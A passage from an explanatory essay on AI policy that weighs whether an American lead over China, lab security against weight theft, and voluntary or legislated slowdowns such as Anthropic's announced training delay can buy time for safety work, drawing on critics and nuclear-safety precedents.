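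On Parrack's view, stolen weights would also close less of the gap than a lead counted in months suggests, as long as the export controls hold. A thief who takes a model doesn't get the chips to run thousands of copies of it. Chips matter less to someone worried about terrorists, because a single copy can do harm.

### Who has promised to spend the lead?

An illustrative calculation shows why this question matters. Suppose the lead is L months, a thief has a probability p of erasing it, and the leader is willing to spend a share s of it on safety. The expected time for safety work is then:

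time = (1 − p) × s × L

If the leader is eight months ahead, faces a 50% chance of theft and is willing to spend half its lead on safety, the expected time for safety is two months. Better security that cut the chance of theft to 30% would raise that to 2.8 months. If the leader won't spend any of its lead on safety, better security adds no time for it, but may still be worth having for other reasons, including keeping the model from criminals.

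The American government has made no such promise. Trump gave the lead as his reason for delaying even a voluntary review. Rendall and colleagues report that in September, while dismissing calls for a slowdown, he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner's plan assumed that Washington would treat safety as an important goal once it was ahead. Rendall and colleagues answered that the Trump administration had announced that it was pursuing global dominance but had shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

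Anthropic has come closest to using a lead to make time for safety work. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend). It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Anthropic had already begun working with the embedded evaluators he proposed in September.

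A six-week delay matters to a company, and it is about a fifth of a lead of seven to eight months. But Anthropic gave up part of its own lead over competitors, not America's lead over China, because OpenAI and Google could continue. Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days.

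Amodei seems to accept that one company can't do this alone. In his second essay, he proposed laws that would set "speed limits" to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and would control the pace of frontier development at all companies. He still opposed stopping development entirely, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted to negotiate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

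Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 lab employees, including senior people from all the major Western labs, asked for the same kind of help. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In a passage quoted by Reece (2026), they wrote that society might need a way to gain time to deal with new risks, improve security and tighten oversight.

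The employees wanted time partly so that labs could become secure, which reverses the usual argument, made by Aschenbrenner, that security would give America time. Both can be right, but a lab that is not yet secure has to decide whether time or security comes first. In December 2026, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, drew the opposite conclusion to Aschenbrenner's and argued that labs with poor security should not push ahead.

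Aschenbrenner's premise in Situational Awareness, that theft would make America's investment worthless, supports the conclusion that racing ahead with poorly secured labs adds risk without adding a lead. If China can steal from the labs as they are, each new American model also moves China forward, and any criminal able to steal it gets a more dangerous tool. The case for racing ahead anyway depends on thieves being slow or unlucky, or lacking the chips to benefit.

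Others objected that any slowdown helps Beijing. Leavy (2026) took Trump's side in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published in UnHerd, a British magazine. One reply is that most safety measures slow development only a little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* started from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimated that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1 to 2%. That estimate covers rules such as testing and disclosure, but not a slowdown long enough to give Amodei his extra year or two. He hoped companies could arrange such a slowdown together without losing the American lead.

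### Does talk of a race make the danger worse?

Some critics think joining the two arguments does harm, because talk of a race with China weakens the safety standards that the lead is supposed to make possible. Khlaaf and Myers West make this point using the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, developed early methods for deciding how much risk the public should bear from a technology. He suggested nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. The United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union at the time, and having a dangerous rival did not stop it from setting limits.

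Engineers still turn such limits into targets they can test. Under one common standard, a safety system in the highest class may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this practice with general tests of what a model can do. They also warn that the armed forces use commercial models without separating them from the versions sold to everyone else, which gives attackers more ways in.

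Their criticism applies to lab security too. RAND's levels describe which attackers a lab should stop but do not set an acceptable chance of theft. European officials let each company choose the attackers it prepares for, and Anthropic wants each company to match its security to the harm a breach could do. No public body has decided what chance of losing a dangerous model is tolerable.

One reply is that the risk of theft is harder to estimate than the risk of a valve failing. Engineers can count how often valves fail, but spies change their methods when defences improve, so a precise figure for theft would be mostly guesswork. Lawmakers could still decide which attackers a lab must withstand before it trains a model of a given ability, without claiming to know the exact risk.

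Rendall and colleagues object to the race itself because America could lose, the rivalry could cause a war, and people could lose control of AI as each side cuts corners on safety. They also point out that a lead helps only against the rivals it was measured against. A 2020 survey found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at general AI, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If the leader spends its lead making its own system safe, a less careful developer could still finish an unsafe one later.

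They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by what it says and does in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that American-linked actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of such a race. They warn that China might begin to race if Washington keeps insisting that it already is. But public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government planning to catch up by surprise would have reason to hide its plans.

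Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed with Amodei that America can't stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. Bauschard asked how a small advantage in models would become military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also saw a contradiction in Amodei's argument, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, Amodei has little reason to assume that Americans would still control it.

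A defender of lab security can accept much of this. Better security for American model weights does not threaten China the way a faster American programme does, and it can reduce the pressure to race by making it less likely that a rival suddenly catches up. China might still see heavily guarded labs as a sign that America is preparing a decisive move. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate and joint work on safety harder.

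They suggest sharing what makes AI safe while competing on the rest. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other's weapons to go off by accident. A lab could similarly publish its safety methods while guarding its weights and its methods for making models more capable.

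The two kinds of method can be hard to separate. RAND's example of an insight worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Someone who fears an uncontrolled AI would want Chinese labs to have a method like that, while someone who fears losing the lead would want to keep it secret.
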